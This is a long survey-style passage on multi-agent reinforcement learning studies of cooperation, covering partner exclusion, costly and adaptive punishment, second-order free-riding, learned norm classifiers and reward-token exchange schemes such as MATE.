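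Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. An agent that defects always gets a random new partner, who cooperates with probability 0.5. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and such a partner is probably from the cooperative half. On average, its next partner cooperates with probability 0.66. The difference of 0.16 equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities. If everyone cooperated with the same probability, the variance would be zero and keeping a partner would have no benefit.

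Let b be the value of a partner's cooperation and c′ the amount an agent gains by defecting. Over two rounds, Russell and colleagues prove that cooperation rises on average if

b × variance > 2c′

Longer interactions make cooperation more attractive, because an agent can keep a good partner for longer. When partners always stay together or always separate, the population ends up defecting. Simulations with 1,000 agents closely matched the theory. However, the populations split into agents that nearly always cooperated and agents that nearly always defected, so exclusion allowed cooperation to survive but did not reform the exploiters.

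The dilemma in these simulations was also very mild, with b = 3 and c′ = 0.1. In the all-or-nothing public goods game with r = 1.5, b is 7.5 and c′ is 2.5. The variance cannot exceed 0.25, so a player who cooperates in the first of two rounds gains at most 7.5 × 0.25 = 1.875 in the second, less than the 2.5 they give up. Exclusion alone could work in that game only if interactions lasted longer than two rounds.

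Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, let agents learn when to rewire as well as how to play. They ran 50,000 Q-learners on a network with hubs and used no fines. Each agent learned separately about each neighbour, and could leave a neighbour that had defected while the agent cooperated. The program then matched mostly cooperative agents with other cooperators, and mostly defecting agents with other defectors. This stopped exploiters from using rewiring to look for victims, the problem that led de Jong and Tuyls to rule out free choice.

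Weng and Lee measured temptation as the extra reward for defecting against a cooperator, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. When agents could reconsider their links every round, more than 90% of actions were cooperative up to a temptation of about 0.18. When agents could reconsider only every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply, especially at temptations above 0.15. It partly recovered in mild dilemmas when the interval was 10,000 rounds. The public goods game with r = 1.5 has a temptation of 0.5, well above the maximum of 0.3 that Weng and Lee tested.

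Together, these experiments contradict the general form of de Jong and Tuyls's claim. Agents can learn to cooperate from their own reward, without fines, if they take future games into account. The evidence for exclusion without any retaliation is much weaker and so far comes only from mild dilemmas.

### Combining partner selection, reputation and punishment

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) studied several sanctions in the same population. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and each experiment had 20 repetitions. Every agent had separate neural networks for playing, punishing and, where the experiment allowed it, choosing partners. Further tests with up to 30 agents gave similar results.

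After each round, agents could punish. Direct punishment comes from an agent's own partner, and third-party punishment comes from an agent that was not involved in the game. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested six combinations, using each type alone and both together, with either random partners or partners that agents chose at the start of an episode.

Agents chose partners by reputation, a public score that rose by 1 for cooperating and fell by 1 for defecting. Punishment affected the score too:

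| Act | Punisher's reward | Target's reward | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, costly version | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| Punishing a defector, profitable version | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −3 |

In the version where punishing reduced the punisher's own reward, all six populations stopped punishing and ended up defecting. The chance to earn a better reputation and attract better partners was not enough to keep agents punishing at a loss. In the version where punishing increased the punisher's reward, all six populations learned to cooperate.

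With direct punishment, agents at first punished many cooperators, and cooperation rose sharply only after about 350 episodes. It then levelled off with roughly a tenth of the population still defecting. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, and combining the two produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But populations that used both earned the least in total, because agents had twice as many chances to punish and continued to punish some cooperators, which destroyed 13 units of reward each time. Populations that combined direct punishment with partner selection earned the most.

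Partner selection increased cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed out small cycles in which agents went back to defecting and were punished again. This fits de Jong and Tuyls's view that exclusion strengthens fines. Under third-party punishment, with or without direct punishment, partner selection slightly slowed the rise of cooperation, possibly because the agents had more to learn.

These experiments do not show whether exclusion works alone, because all six combinations allowed punishment. In an additional test without punishment or partner selection, agents had only reputations and their memory of past games, and they all defected. Information about exploiters was therefore not enough when agents could not avoid or punish them, but the test did not cover agents that could avoid exploiters without punishing them.

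The closest test is the costly version with partner selection, since its agents could still choose partners after they had given up punishing. Their defection is only weak evidence for de Jong and Tuyls's claim, because an agent that defected kept its partner for the rest of the ten rounds, whereas the agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained could choose again after every game. The punishing network also still acted at random a fifth of the time, so cooperators continued to lose reward to arbitrary punishment.

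## Getting agents to bear the cost of punishing

The agents that Dasgupta and Musolesi trained stopped punishing when it reduced their own reward, and cooperation collapsed. To see why, suppose four agents play the public goods game with C = 10 and r = 2, and one defects. Each contributor can give up c = 1 of its own reward to reduce the defector's by e = 3.

| Contributors that punish | Reward of a punisher | Reward of a contributor that doesn't punish | Reward of the defector |
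|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 0 | – | 5 | 15 |

The defector would earn 10 by contributing, so two fines are enough to deter it. The first contributor to stop punishing therefore saves 1, and the defector is still deterred. If another one stops, defecting again earns more than contributing. Leaving the punishing to others in this way is called second-order free-riding. Price and colleagues (2002) describe punishment as itself a public good, and add that the problem recurs at every higher level, since anyone who punishes the non-punishers also bears a cost that others can avoid.

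An agent that looks ahead might still fine the defector. If two fines persuade the defector to contribute from the next round on, each of the others gains 5 per round, far more than the 1 that a fine costs. But a learner that counts only the current round's reward registers only the cost, and in a large group an agent can rarely tell whether its own fine was decisive.

### When inequity aversion makes punishing worthwhile

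An inequity-averse agent has another reason to punish, because its utility falls when others are ahead. With two agents, a fine costs the punisher c and narrows the gap by e − c, so punishing raises its utility when

α(e − c) > c

With c = 1 and e = 3, α must be more than 0.5, so the α of 0.6 that de Jong and Tuyls gave their ultimatum players is just enough.

In a larger group, the punisher also falls behind the contributors that did not punish. Suppose n − 1 agents have contributed equally, one has defected, and only one agent punishes. The punisher's utility changes by

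−c + α(e − c) / (n − 1) − α(n − 2)c / (n − 1)

which is positive when

e/c > (n − 1)(1 + α) / α

At α = 0.6, the fine has to be at least 2.7 times its cost with two agents, 8 times with four and 51 times with twenty. Raising α lowers the required ratio of fine to cost, e/c, but the ratio must always be more than n − 1. In the four-agent example e/c is exactly 3, so no agent would punish alone, however much it disliked being behind.

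This may explain why a single envious agent was enough to stop overharvesting in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. Each fine took 50 units of reward from the target and 1 from the punisher. At that ratio, a lone punisher in a group of five needs an α of only 0.09.

The economists who devised the inequity-aversion formula found the same condition for a lone punisher, and extended it to k agents that share the task:

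e/c > [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (k − 1)(α + β)] / α

Each extra punisher makes the condition easier to meet. There is one fewer contributor for the others to fall behind, and an agent that left the work to its fellow punishers would end up ahead of them, which β makes unattractive. The punishers must also prefer to contribute when everyone else does, which requires r/n + β to be at least 1. A β of 0.6 satisfies this in the four-agent game and gives these thresholds:

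| Agents that punish | e/c needed when α = 0.6 | α needed when e/c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | no α is high enough |
| 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9 |

If enough agents meet the condition, the threat of fines is credible, so there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes and nobody has to pay to impose a fine. But the same preferences also allow an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

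The economists compared their theory with an experiment in which people in groups of four could fine each other, at a cost to the punisher of about a fifth of what the target lost. At that cost, a lone punisher needs an α of 1.5, while three punishers need 0.45 each. They calculated that 61% of random groups would contain enough willing punishers, using a rough distribution of preferences based on ultimatum games. In the experiment, about 80% of players contributed everything in the last round, whereas 73% of players in similar games without fines contributed nothing. The match is loose, but it suggests that a minority who resent being exploited can discipline a selfish majority.

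### What happens when owners switch punishment off

A designer can program agents to follow a set rule for punishing, as de Jong and Tuyls did in their public goods simulations. The agents in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* learn how to play, but a formula decides when they punish. An agent begins by punishing every defection it detects. It then punishes a given target with a probability equal to the share of past periods in which punishing that target seemed to work.

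These agents do pay to fine others, sometimes far more than the fine itself. In the five-player public goods game with an endowment of 1, they cooperated fully with a fine of 0.3 even when imposing it cost the punisher 1.4. Neither a selfish agent nor an inequity-averse one would make that trade, since it leaves the punisher further behind.

If one owner disables such a rule, their agent avoids the cost of punishing while the others continue to punish. Defection is still deterred as long as the remaining fines add up to at least the gain from defecting. In the four-agent game, the group can lose one punisher and still deter defection.

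Giving agents a preference such as inequity aversion is more fragile, because one owner's decision can change how the other agents behave. Suppose all three contributors in that game have α = 1 and β = 0.6. The threshold is 0.9, so all three punish. If one owner then makes its agent contribute without punishing, the threshold for the other two rises to 2.4 and they stop punishing too. The simpler utility in de Jong and Tuyls's network model avoids this effect, because it compares an agent only with its partner and ignores what other contributors do.

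Another option is to give agents an artificial reward for punishing. If the reward exists only in the training signal, an owner can leave it out. The reward can also distort what the agents learn. *Adaptive Punishment* tested the Classifier Norm Model, which rewards agents for punishing in line with the group, on a game where two agents collect coins. The agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

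Punishment is harder to abandon when the system actually pays a bonus for it. In the profitable version of Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, for example, an owner that disabled punishment would have lost income. But then somebody has to fund the bonuses and check that the fines fall on actual defectors, which brings back much of the central authority that decentralised sanctions were supposed to replace.

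### Learning whether to punish

The remaining option is to let agents learn from their own reward whether punishing is worthwhile. Dong, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), using a game with ten learners. An agent could contribute, defect, stay out for a fixed reward of 1, or contribute and also pay 0.35 per defector to reduce each defector's reward by 2.

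An agent's expected reward is lower if it punishes than if it only contributes, by c times the expected number of defectors among the other agents. If each of the nine others defects 10% of the time, punishing lowers an agent's expected reward by 0.315 per game and brings it no benefit within that game. So the learners gave up punishing, defectors then exploited the contributors, and agents began to stay out of the game. The population ended without cooperation regardless of where it started.

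One of the two remedies Dong and colleagues found was for punishers to also fine contributors that did not punish. With these fines, a population in which nearly everyone punished became stable, but only one of the three runs they show reached this state. The other two kept cycling without stable cooperation.

The other remedy relies on homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate. Here, agents that act alike should also punish alike. In the simple game, contributors whose punishing habit was in the minority switched to the majority's habit, whether that was to punish or not, with a probability of 0.2. This stabilised cooperation from a wider range of starting points than fining the non-punishers did. A version for longer games also produced stable cooperation, whereas earlier methods had swung between cooperation and defection.

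However, homophily pushes agents towards whatever most contributors already do, so it also entrenches free-riding if most of them don't punish. The designer also adds it to the learning rule, and an owner who removes it gets an agent that contributes, never punishes and earns slightly more than its neighbours.

The calculation for the simple game leaves out any later benefit from reforming a defector. That benefit could matter in longer games, but Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents gave up costly punishment even with ten rounds per episode. *Adaptive Punishment* also reports that adding a punishing action to ordinary independent learners often fails to produce cooperation.

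### Why people punish anyway

People are not programmed to punish, so researchers have looked for conditions under which punishers would outcompete those who leave punishment to others. The explanations proposed so far all need special conditions, but Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, overstates the difficulty in writing that theorists had been unable to show how costly punishment could help cooperation to evolve.

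Reputation may give agents a reason to bear the cost of punishing, since a person who punishes exploiters may look like a good partner and gain from later dealings. However, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak found in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* that reputation makes punishment efficient only in a narrow range of cases. In the standard model, agents can already sanction someone at no cost by refusing to help them, so a costly fine has to achieve more than that refusal. Reputation also failed to make costly punishment work among Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents.

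Optional participation has stronger support. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, simulated players who copy those with higher payoffs. When everyone had to play, only defectors survived. When players could opt out for a modest fixed payoff, the population repeatedly escaped from defection. Players leave because staying out gives them a higher payoff than playing with defectors. Once few are left, small groups of contributors do well again, and punishers get repeated chances to establish themselves. In a limiting case that can be solved analytically, punishers make up about 94% of a population of 100 in the long run, even though they lose as much by imposing a fine as the fined player does.

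The learners that Dong and colleagues trained could also stay out, but they stopped punishing. The difference probably comes from how the two populations change. Imitators rarely try anything new, so when everyone contributes, punishers do as well as other contributors and disappear only by chance. Learners that keep experimenting still defect now and then, so punishers always do slightly worse than agents that only contribute.

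Group selection also depends on punishers losing little, compared with contributors who don't punish, when defection is rare. A modest advantage for groups with many punishers could then outweigh that loss. The groups must be separate and compete, with little movement between them. A designer could arrange this by training several populations and copying the most successful, but the twenty companies on a shared server are a single group, and each gains by letting the others punish.

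People might also punish those who fail to punish, but Hilbe and colleagues (2014) note that they typically refuse to. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues also point out that while everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would punish and who would free-ride on others' punishing. Pool punishment avoids this problem because anyone who doesn't pay into the punishment fund is identified before the game starts, but the fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish.

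Theorists are still looking for other ways to reduce second-order free-riding. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) lets the factor that multiplies the pool depend on how common the strategies are, and analyses when this helps. A designer could use this only if they can adjust the return on contributions.

### Whether selfish learners win in the long run

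If owners choose how their agents learn, a socially minded learning rule will last only if it benefits the owner who chooses it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) tests this with pairs of players. In its main example, each player can give up 1 point in each round to give the other 2. A player's strategy sets how likely the player is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, and the player learns by trying small changes to that strategy.

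A selfish learner keeps a change if its own payoff rises. A fairness-mediated team learner instead keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are equal. As the gap between their payoffs grows, it more often keeps changes that narrow the gap. With the settings for this game, it tries to raise the total 61% of the time at a gap of 0.1 and only about 1% of the time at a gap of 0.3.

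Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs. When one of them used the fairness-minded rule instead, most runs ended close to full cooperation. Even when both players began by always defecting, the fairness-minded learner started to cooperate conditionally, which made cooperation the selfish player's best reply. The rule had to optimise both total payoff and equality. When a learner optimised only the total, its partner exploited it, and when it optimised only equality, the payoffs were equal but low.

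McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules spread according to how much they earned. Selfish learning won with fewer than about 20 learning steps, but after about 60 the fairness-minded rule took over whatever its starting share. A selfish learner never earned less than its fairness-minded partner, but selfish learning lost in these longer runs because selfish learners did badly against each other. It could survive in games where two selfish players reach the highest total payoff, even if they divide it unequally.

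The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without being told it was one. Cooperating raised a player's earnings by the same amount whether the program was generous or extortionate. Cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against the strongly generous program but stayed at about a third against the strongly extortionate one, so people gave up money rather than let an unfair partner get further ahead. Each of these groups had only 16 participants, but the difference was large, and it disappeared when players knew they faced a program.

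This is good evidence that an owner with a long horizon can profit from a fairness-minded agent. It is much weaker evidence about getting agents to bear the cost of fining others, because the games had only two players. There was no third party to free-ride on anyone's enforcement, and a player could respond to unfairness by cooperating less. Roberts explains that an agent in a larger group cannot retaliate against one defector in this way without damaging cooperation with everyone else.

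### Solved or assumed away

The options differ in whether an owner that cares only about its agent's reward would leave punishment switched on. Such an owner would switch it off if it came from fixed rules, built-in preferences or bonuses that exist only in training. These methods assume that agents will punish instead of solving the second-order problem, so de Jong and Tuyls's results show what happens once agents punish, but not that their owners would want them to. Homophily has the same weakness, since it works only while owners leave it in place.

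Paying agents real rewards for punishing works, but it requires a funder and an inspector. Fining non-punishers works if most agents already do it and can see who has failed to punish, but it leaves open who will punish an agent that doesn't impose these fines. Making participation optional works among agents that imitate others, but there is no evidence so far that it works for agents that learn from their own reward.

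A designer who controls only some of the agents can still make a fixed rule work by assuming that no others will punish. The combined fines from the designer's own agents must then exceed what a player gains by defecting. In the twenty-player game with r = 3 and an endowment of 1, a designer with five agents would need to set each agent's fine above 0.17, and those five would bear the whole cost of enforcement.

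## Recognising violations in tasks that unfold over time

In a public goods game, each agent's contribution is a number that its partners can see. Sequential social dilemmas have no such number, so agents have to work out from each other's behaviour whether they are defecting.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) treated cooperation as a property of a policy, the rule that selects an agent's action in each situation, rather than of a single action. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. One shot is little evidence that a policy is uncooperative, so they measured how often each policy fired. They classed a policy as cooperative if its firing rate was below one threshold and as defecting if it was above a second, higher threshold. Policies between the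 two belonged to neither group. A game is a sequential social dilemma if the average rewards from pairing policies drawn from the two groups have the structure of a social dilemma.

The researchers could count shots over an episode of 1,000 steps, but an agent inside the game sees only part of the map and has to decide much sooner. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector, a network trained on examples of full cooperation and full defection that could then rank policies in between. A designer may not have such examples for agents that other people built. In *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that had to detect cooperation were worse at avoiding exploitation and encouraging others to cooperate than agents that received this information directly.

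### Penalty actions

The simplest design gives agents an extra action for punishing and lets them learn when to use it. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), an agent chooses its own move and, before seeing its partner's move, also names one for which it wants to penalise the partner. If the partner makes that move, the program transfers the penalty from the partner to the agent. The agent doesn't have to recognise violations itself because the program checks the partner's move.

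With a penalty of 2, selfish learners in a two-player prisoner's dilemma cooperated fully after about 500 rounds. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, paired at random for the penalties, more than 90% cooperated. The penalties in these larger games were far larger than the gain from defecting. With 64 agents, defecting gained an agent 0.97, and the penalty was 160.

About 50 of those 64 agents learned to contribute and penalise defection. Another 10 contributed but penalised contribution, and the last four defected and penalised contribution. The scheme rewards a correct bet on a move, whether or not the move was a violation. With 60 of 64 agents contributing, a bet on contribution wins about 150 per round on average, and a bet on defection only about 10. Agents that kept experimenting would probably discover this and start penalising contribution. Schmid and colleagues suggest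 that in the two-player game, which has no stable equilibrium with penalties, cooperation may have lasted because the agents gradually stopped experimenting. The same may be true here.

These games also have only two moves, each with a fixed meaning. In a simulated world, a step to the left may be harmless or may take another agent's coin, so agents can't recognise a violation from the move alone.

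### Learning from what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents learn what counts as a violation from what others punish. Their Classifier Norm Model has three parts:

1. Whenever an agent has another in range of its punishing beam, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval.
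2. Every agent receives all these records. It uses them to train its own classifier, a network that estimates from an image how likely the group is to punish the behaviour shown.
3. During training, an agent earns a bonus for firing when its classifier puts that probability at 50% or more. It loses twice as much for firing when the probability is lower.

The model was tested in two games where agents must both agree on what work to do and share it out. In the first, 16 agents plant berries in three colours, and a colour grows faster the more common it is. Half prefer red and half prefer green. The second is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, in which apples grow only if the agents concentrate on removing one type.

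In both games, agents with the classifier coordinated better and collected more in total than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties they received. They fired about as many punishing shots as ordinary learners in the berry game and more in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how they used punishment.

The games made violations unusually easy to see. Agents took on the colour of the berry they had last planted or the pollution they had last cleaned, and turned grey after eating. A classifier could therefore spot a free-rider from a single image. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs such a visual cue, and suggest that a classifier trained on short video clips could recognise other norms.

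They also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because total reward rose early and then fell when it kept learning. The classifier may have lost its ability to recognise violations once agents stopped committing them. It may also have learned to classify cooperation as a violation, because agents still punished some cooperators while experimenting. Freezing the classifier avoids both problems, but it then cannot learn a new norm if circumstances change.

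The classifier learns what the group punishes, which may differ from what harms the group. Some populations settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early punishments happened to favour them.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe learning as decentralised apart from the sanctions, since agents keep their rewards and policies private. That is a large exception, because every agent needs a record of every sanction, every decision not to sanction, and what the deciding agent saw at the time. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine self-driving cars reading from and writing to a shared database. If the twenty companies on a shared server used such a database, somebody would have to run it, and a dishonest program could fill it with false records. Agents that trained only on sanctions they observed themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the full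 record.

Newcomers may also learn less from public sanctions than a designer would hope. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed language-model agents in simulated communities with an arbitrary hidden rule, where everyone could see who was breaking it. After 200 steps of practice, the best model tested completed its task without a violation in 55% of trials. Another model did so in 44% of trials, but in 91% when the experimenters told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. The models corrected their beliefs mainly after their own violations, and much less after seeing others penalised.

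### When agents should do different jobs

If a group needs only a few cleaners, punishing everyone who isn't cleaning makes no sense. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) therefore makes sanctions depend on the roles of both the agent imposing them and the agent receiving them.

In one game, agents on a grid repeatedly choose to forage, hunt, clean or stand guard. Hunting gives a reward of 6, more than foraging, but only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaning and guarding give no reward, although waste and raids can wipe out everyone's rewards. A norm is a table that lists how much reward an agent in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. Unlike the fines in earlier sections, these sanctions move reward between agents without destroying any.

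A search program starts with a random table, changes it slightly and lets the agents learn their roles again. It keeps the change if the average reward rises enough to justify any extra rules. In a setting with waste but no raids, one search produced two rules: hunters take 1.45 from foragers, and hunters give 0.60 to cleaners. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters then receives 4.8, and a hunter next to a single cleaner keeps 5.4 of its 6. This makes cleaning a reasonable role even for selfish agents, who all became foragers when there were no sanctions.

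Groups with sanctions earned more than groups of altruistic agents, and came closest to the results of a program that assigned every role directly. But the agents could see their neighbours' roles, so they had little to recognise, and the table decided for them whether to sanction. Yaman and colleagues interpret the search as competition between groups with different cultures, but a designer who copied it would need to measure the whole group's reward and impose the winning table on every agent. The search could also fail. In two versions of a second game, about sharing a pasture, only 4 and 7 of 30 searches for simple norms found one that kept the pasture productive.

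### Predicting which actions do harm

Each agent in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* learns from its own reward which actions by others hurt it, and needs no shared record of sanctions.

An observing agent uses a network to judge each of the other agents. The network takes in what the observer sees and what everyone else is doing, and assigns a probability to each action the judged agent could take. Training raises the probabilities of actions that leave the observer with less reward. An additional term spreads the probabilities out so that they don't all go to the single worst action. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, which is 25% when there are four possible actions. The network is trained first and stays fixed while the agents learn their own policies.

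The size of the fine depends on the same probabilities. The most harmful action incurs the full fine, and a defection with 70% of that action's probability incurs 70% of the fine. The punisher's cost shrinks in the same proportion. The table below shows the fractions the network produced in a public goods game where agents could contribute 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. The other columns assume five players, r = 3, and a full fine of 0.7 from each of the four others.

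| Contribution | Fraction of full fine | Total fines | Net cost of contributing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 0.00 | 2.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 2.21 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.96 | 0.08 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each increase in an agent's contribution reduces its total loss, so even an agent that learns in small steps has an incentive to give more. Here the agents receive graded fines without anyone defining a contribution for them.

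However, the network measures harm to one observer, not whether anyone broke a rule. It might flag an agent that takes an apple the observer wanted, even if taking it was fair. The scale is also relative, so when every available action is nearly harmless, the most harmful of them can still exceed the threshold and draw the full fine. The published training formula counts only the observer's reward at the current step, so it is unclear how the network recognises actions whose harm comes later.

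### Giving up on agents that do not respond

An agent punishes a target with a probability equal to the share of past periods in which the agent's fines seemed to work. A period counts as a failure if the target still defects more than a negligible amount and its defection rate either has not fallen since the previous period or is close to its past average.

Against an agent that always defects, the probability of punishment is 1 for the first three periods, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In tests against fixed defectors, punishment was also frequent at first and later declined. This decline saves the punishers from wasting reward, but it also lets an agent outlast the punishment by continuing to defect. In the five-player game above, defecting gains 0.4 and four certain fines take away 2.8. By the tenth period, each punisher acts only an eighth of the time, so the expected fines fall to 0.35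 and defecting is profitable again. An owner who could absorb the early losses would eventually profit from an agent that ignored every fine.

The convergence argument in *Adaptive Punishment* does not account for this decline. It relies on the condition, given in the section on fines, that a defector's combined fines must exceed its gain from defecting. When this condition holds, contributing earns a learner more reward than defecting, however often the others contribute, so it becomes steadily more likely to contribute until it always does.

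The proof assumes that all the others detect every defection and punish it at full strength. It also treats the punishing rule as fixed, so no agent can learn to raise its own reward by no longer punishing. The argument therefore shows that selfish learners will contribute when the others always punish defection, but not that selfish learners would keep punishing.

When fines and punishment costs were varied from 0 to 1.4 in the five-player game, the results were close to the predicted minimum fine of 0.1. Fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost, but a fine of 0.2 did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less. The paper suggests that high costs interfere with learning. This is plausible because an agent's spending on punishment depends on what others do, which adds noise to the rewards from its own choices.

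### Tests in four games

*Adaptive Punishment* also tests the method in four sequential games:

- In the Coin Game, any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking one of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2.
- In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives every agent 6 and costs the one that clears it 4.
- In Stag Hunt, at least two agents must work together to catch a stag for a shared 10 points, while one agent can catch a hare for 1 point.
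- In Foraging, most agents pick berries worth 3. A few can pick forbidden berries worth 4, but this permanently reduces the value of the ordinary ones to 1.

The last three columns give the group's total reward, without deducting fines or the cost of imposing them.

| Game | Agents | Fine and cost per punishment | Full method | Untrained network | Constant punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
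| Snowdrift | 4 | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 12 | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Replacing the trained network with a random one removed most or all of the reward, so punishment helps only if agents can tell what to punish. Punishing every detected defection instead of only some made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. Reducing the probability of punishment matters only against agents that don't respond to being punished.

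The designers chose the fines to offset the gain from defecting. In Stag Hunt, three fines of 0.4 total 1.2, slightly more than a hare is worth. The agents learned to recognise defection, but someone who knew the payoffs had to set the fines.

The full method had the best results in all four games, over five training runs each. Although the comparison methods could also punish, ordinary independent learners kept taking each other's coins, leaving snow for others and hunting hares. D3C, in which agents mix their rewards with those of others, came closest to the full method. It did worse than ordinary learners in Foraging but well in the other three games. A method based on Schmid and colleagues' penalties earned less than ordinary learners in Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging, because its agents pursued the artificial rewards for penalising others.

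A feedback loop could explain why agents using the Classifier Norm Model came to punish every action in the Coin Game, the failure mentioned in the previous section. If two agents happen to punish each other often at first, their classifiers learn to predict punishment for every action, and the conformity bonus then rewards them for punishing. This is a reason for caution about rewarding conformity, but it is weaker evidence against the original design, because the version in *Adaptive Punishment* may differ from the one that Vinitsky and colleagues built. *Adaptive Punishment* cites Yaman and colleagues as the source of its version, and their model has no classifier.

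### Exchanging rewards instead of fines

MATE, short for Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange, avoids classifying actions altogether. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, have agents judge only whether things are going well for them. At every step:

1. An agent compares its situation with what it expected, counting both its current reward and the reward it now expects later. If things are no worse, it sends a token worth 1 to every neighbour.
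2. Each neighbour checks whether its own situation, with the token added, is also no worse than expected. It replies with +1 if so and −1 if not.
3. Each agent adds the highest token and the lowest reply it received to its own reward, and learns from the total.

This example uses a four-agent version of the Coin Game and assumes, for simplicity, that expectations about the future don't change. The agents learn from these totals.

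| What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes a coin of its own colour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes the second agent's coin | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first agent now gets less from stealing the coin than from leaving it. But the two bystanders lose 2 each, more than the first agent does, because the second agent rejects everyone's tokens. MATE responds to harm without identifying who caused it, whereas the network in *Adaptive Punishment* evaluates each agent's actions separately.

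MATE still worked well. It was the most efficient method in Coin Games with two and four agents, ahead of LIO, in which agents learn how much to reward each other. In Harvest with 12 agents, the other methods improved and then declined as agents became more aggressive, while MATE remained stable. A simpler version of MATE that ignored expected future reward did much worse.

Whether the token deters stealing depends heavily on its size. In the simplified calculation, if the token is below 0.5, stealing still earns more than leaving the coin. A token of 2 or more fully compensates the victim, which then accepts the theft, so stealing again earns more. The experiments roughly agree. Phan and colleagues tried five sizes from 0.25 to 4 in the four-agent game. A token of 1 worked best, and larger ones let a single agent bribe the rest.

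Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) found in *MEDIATE* that a token of 1 also failed when they scaled down the rewards in the two-agent game. *MEDIATE* extends MATE by having each agent derive a token value from its own expected rewards and then agree on a common value with the others without revealing its own. Agreement matters because two agents cooperated less when their tokens were worth 1 and 2 than when both used 1 or both used 2. However, the method assumes that agents have similar expectations, and an outside agent could presumably distort the common value by submitting a false one.

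### Agents that break the protocol

Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent breaks MATE's rules by leaving the exchange completely, sending no tokens of its own, or sending tokens but ignoring the replies. In each case the agent escaped the penalties, because these arrive only as replies. In the example above, an agent that sends no tokens learns from a total of 2 if it steals the coin and 1 if it leaves it, so stealing is again the better choice.

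In the four-agent Coin Game, each type of deviation made the group less efficient, most of all when the deviating agent left the exchange completely, though the group still did better than ordinary learners. In Harvest with 12 agents, one deviating agent made no noticeable difference, probably because agents exchange tokens only with others they can see. Lost messages also did more harm in the Coin Game, where cooperation fell when a tenth of transmissions failed, while cooperation in Harvest held up at failure rates of up to 40%.

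These tests show that most of a group can continue to cooperate when one agent breaks the rules. They provide less evidence about whether that agent benefits, because the results are reported only for the whole group. Each test also includes only one such agent.

The sender of a MATE token gives up nothing, and the token affects an agent only if the agent's learning program counts it toward the reward. The agent's owner can leave the tokens out, as with any bonus that exists only in training. A fine that the environment deducts from the agent's actual reward is harder to avoid, because it takes effect whether or not the program counts it.

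## Sanctions among language-model agents

The learning agents in earlier sections learn about fines by being fined, but a language-model agent can read about them before it acts. A language-model agent is a program that developers train to continue text and then tune to follow instructions. At every turn, it receives a prompt with the rules of the game and a record of recent rounds, so it can contribute in the first round because the rules allow fines. Its network does not change during the game, so it can adapt only to what the record shows.

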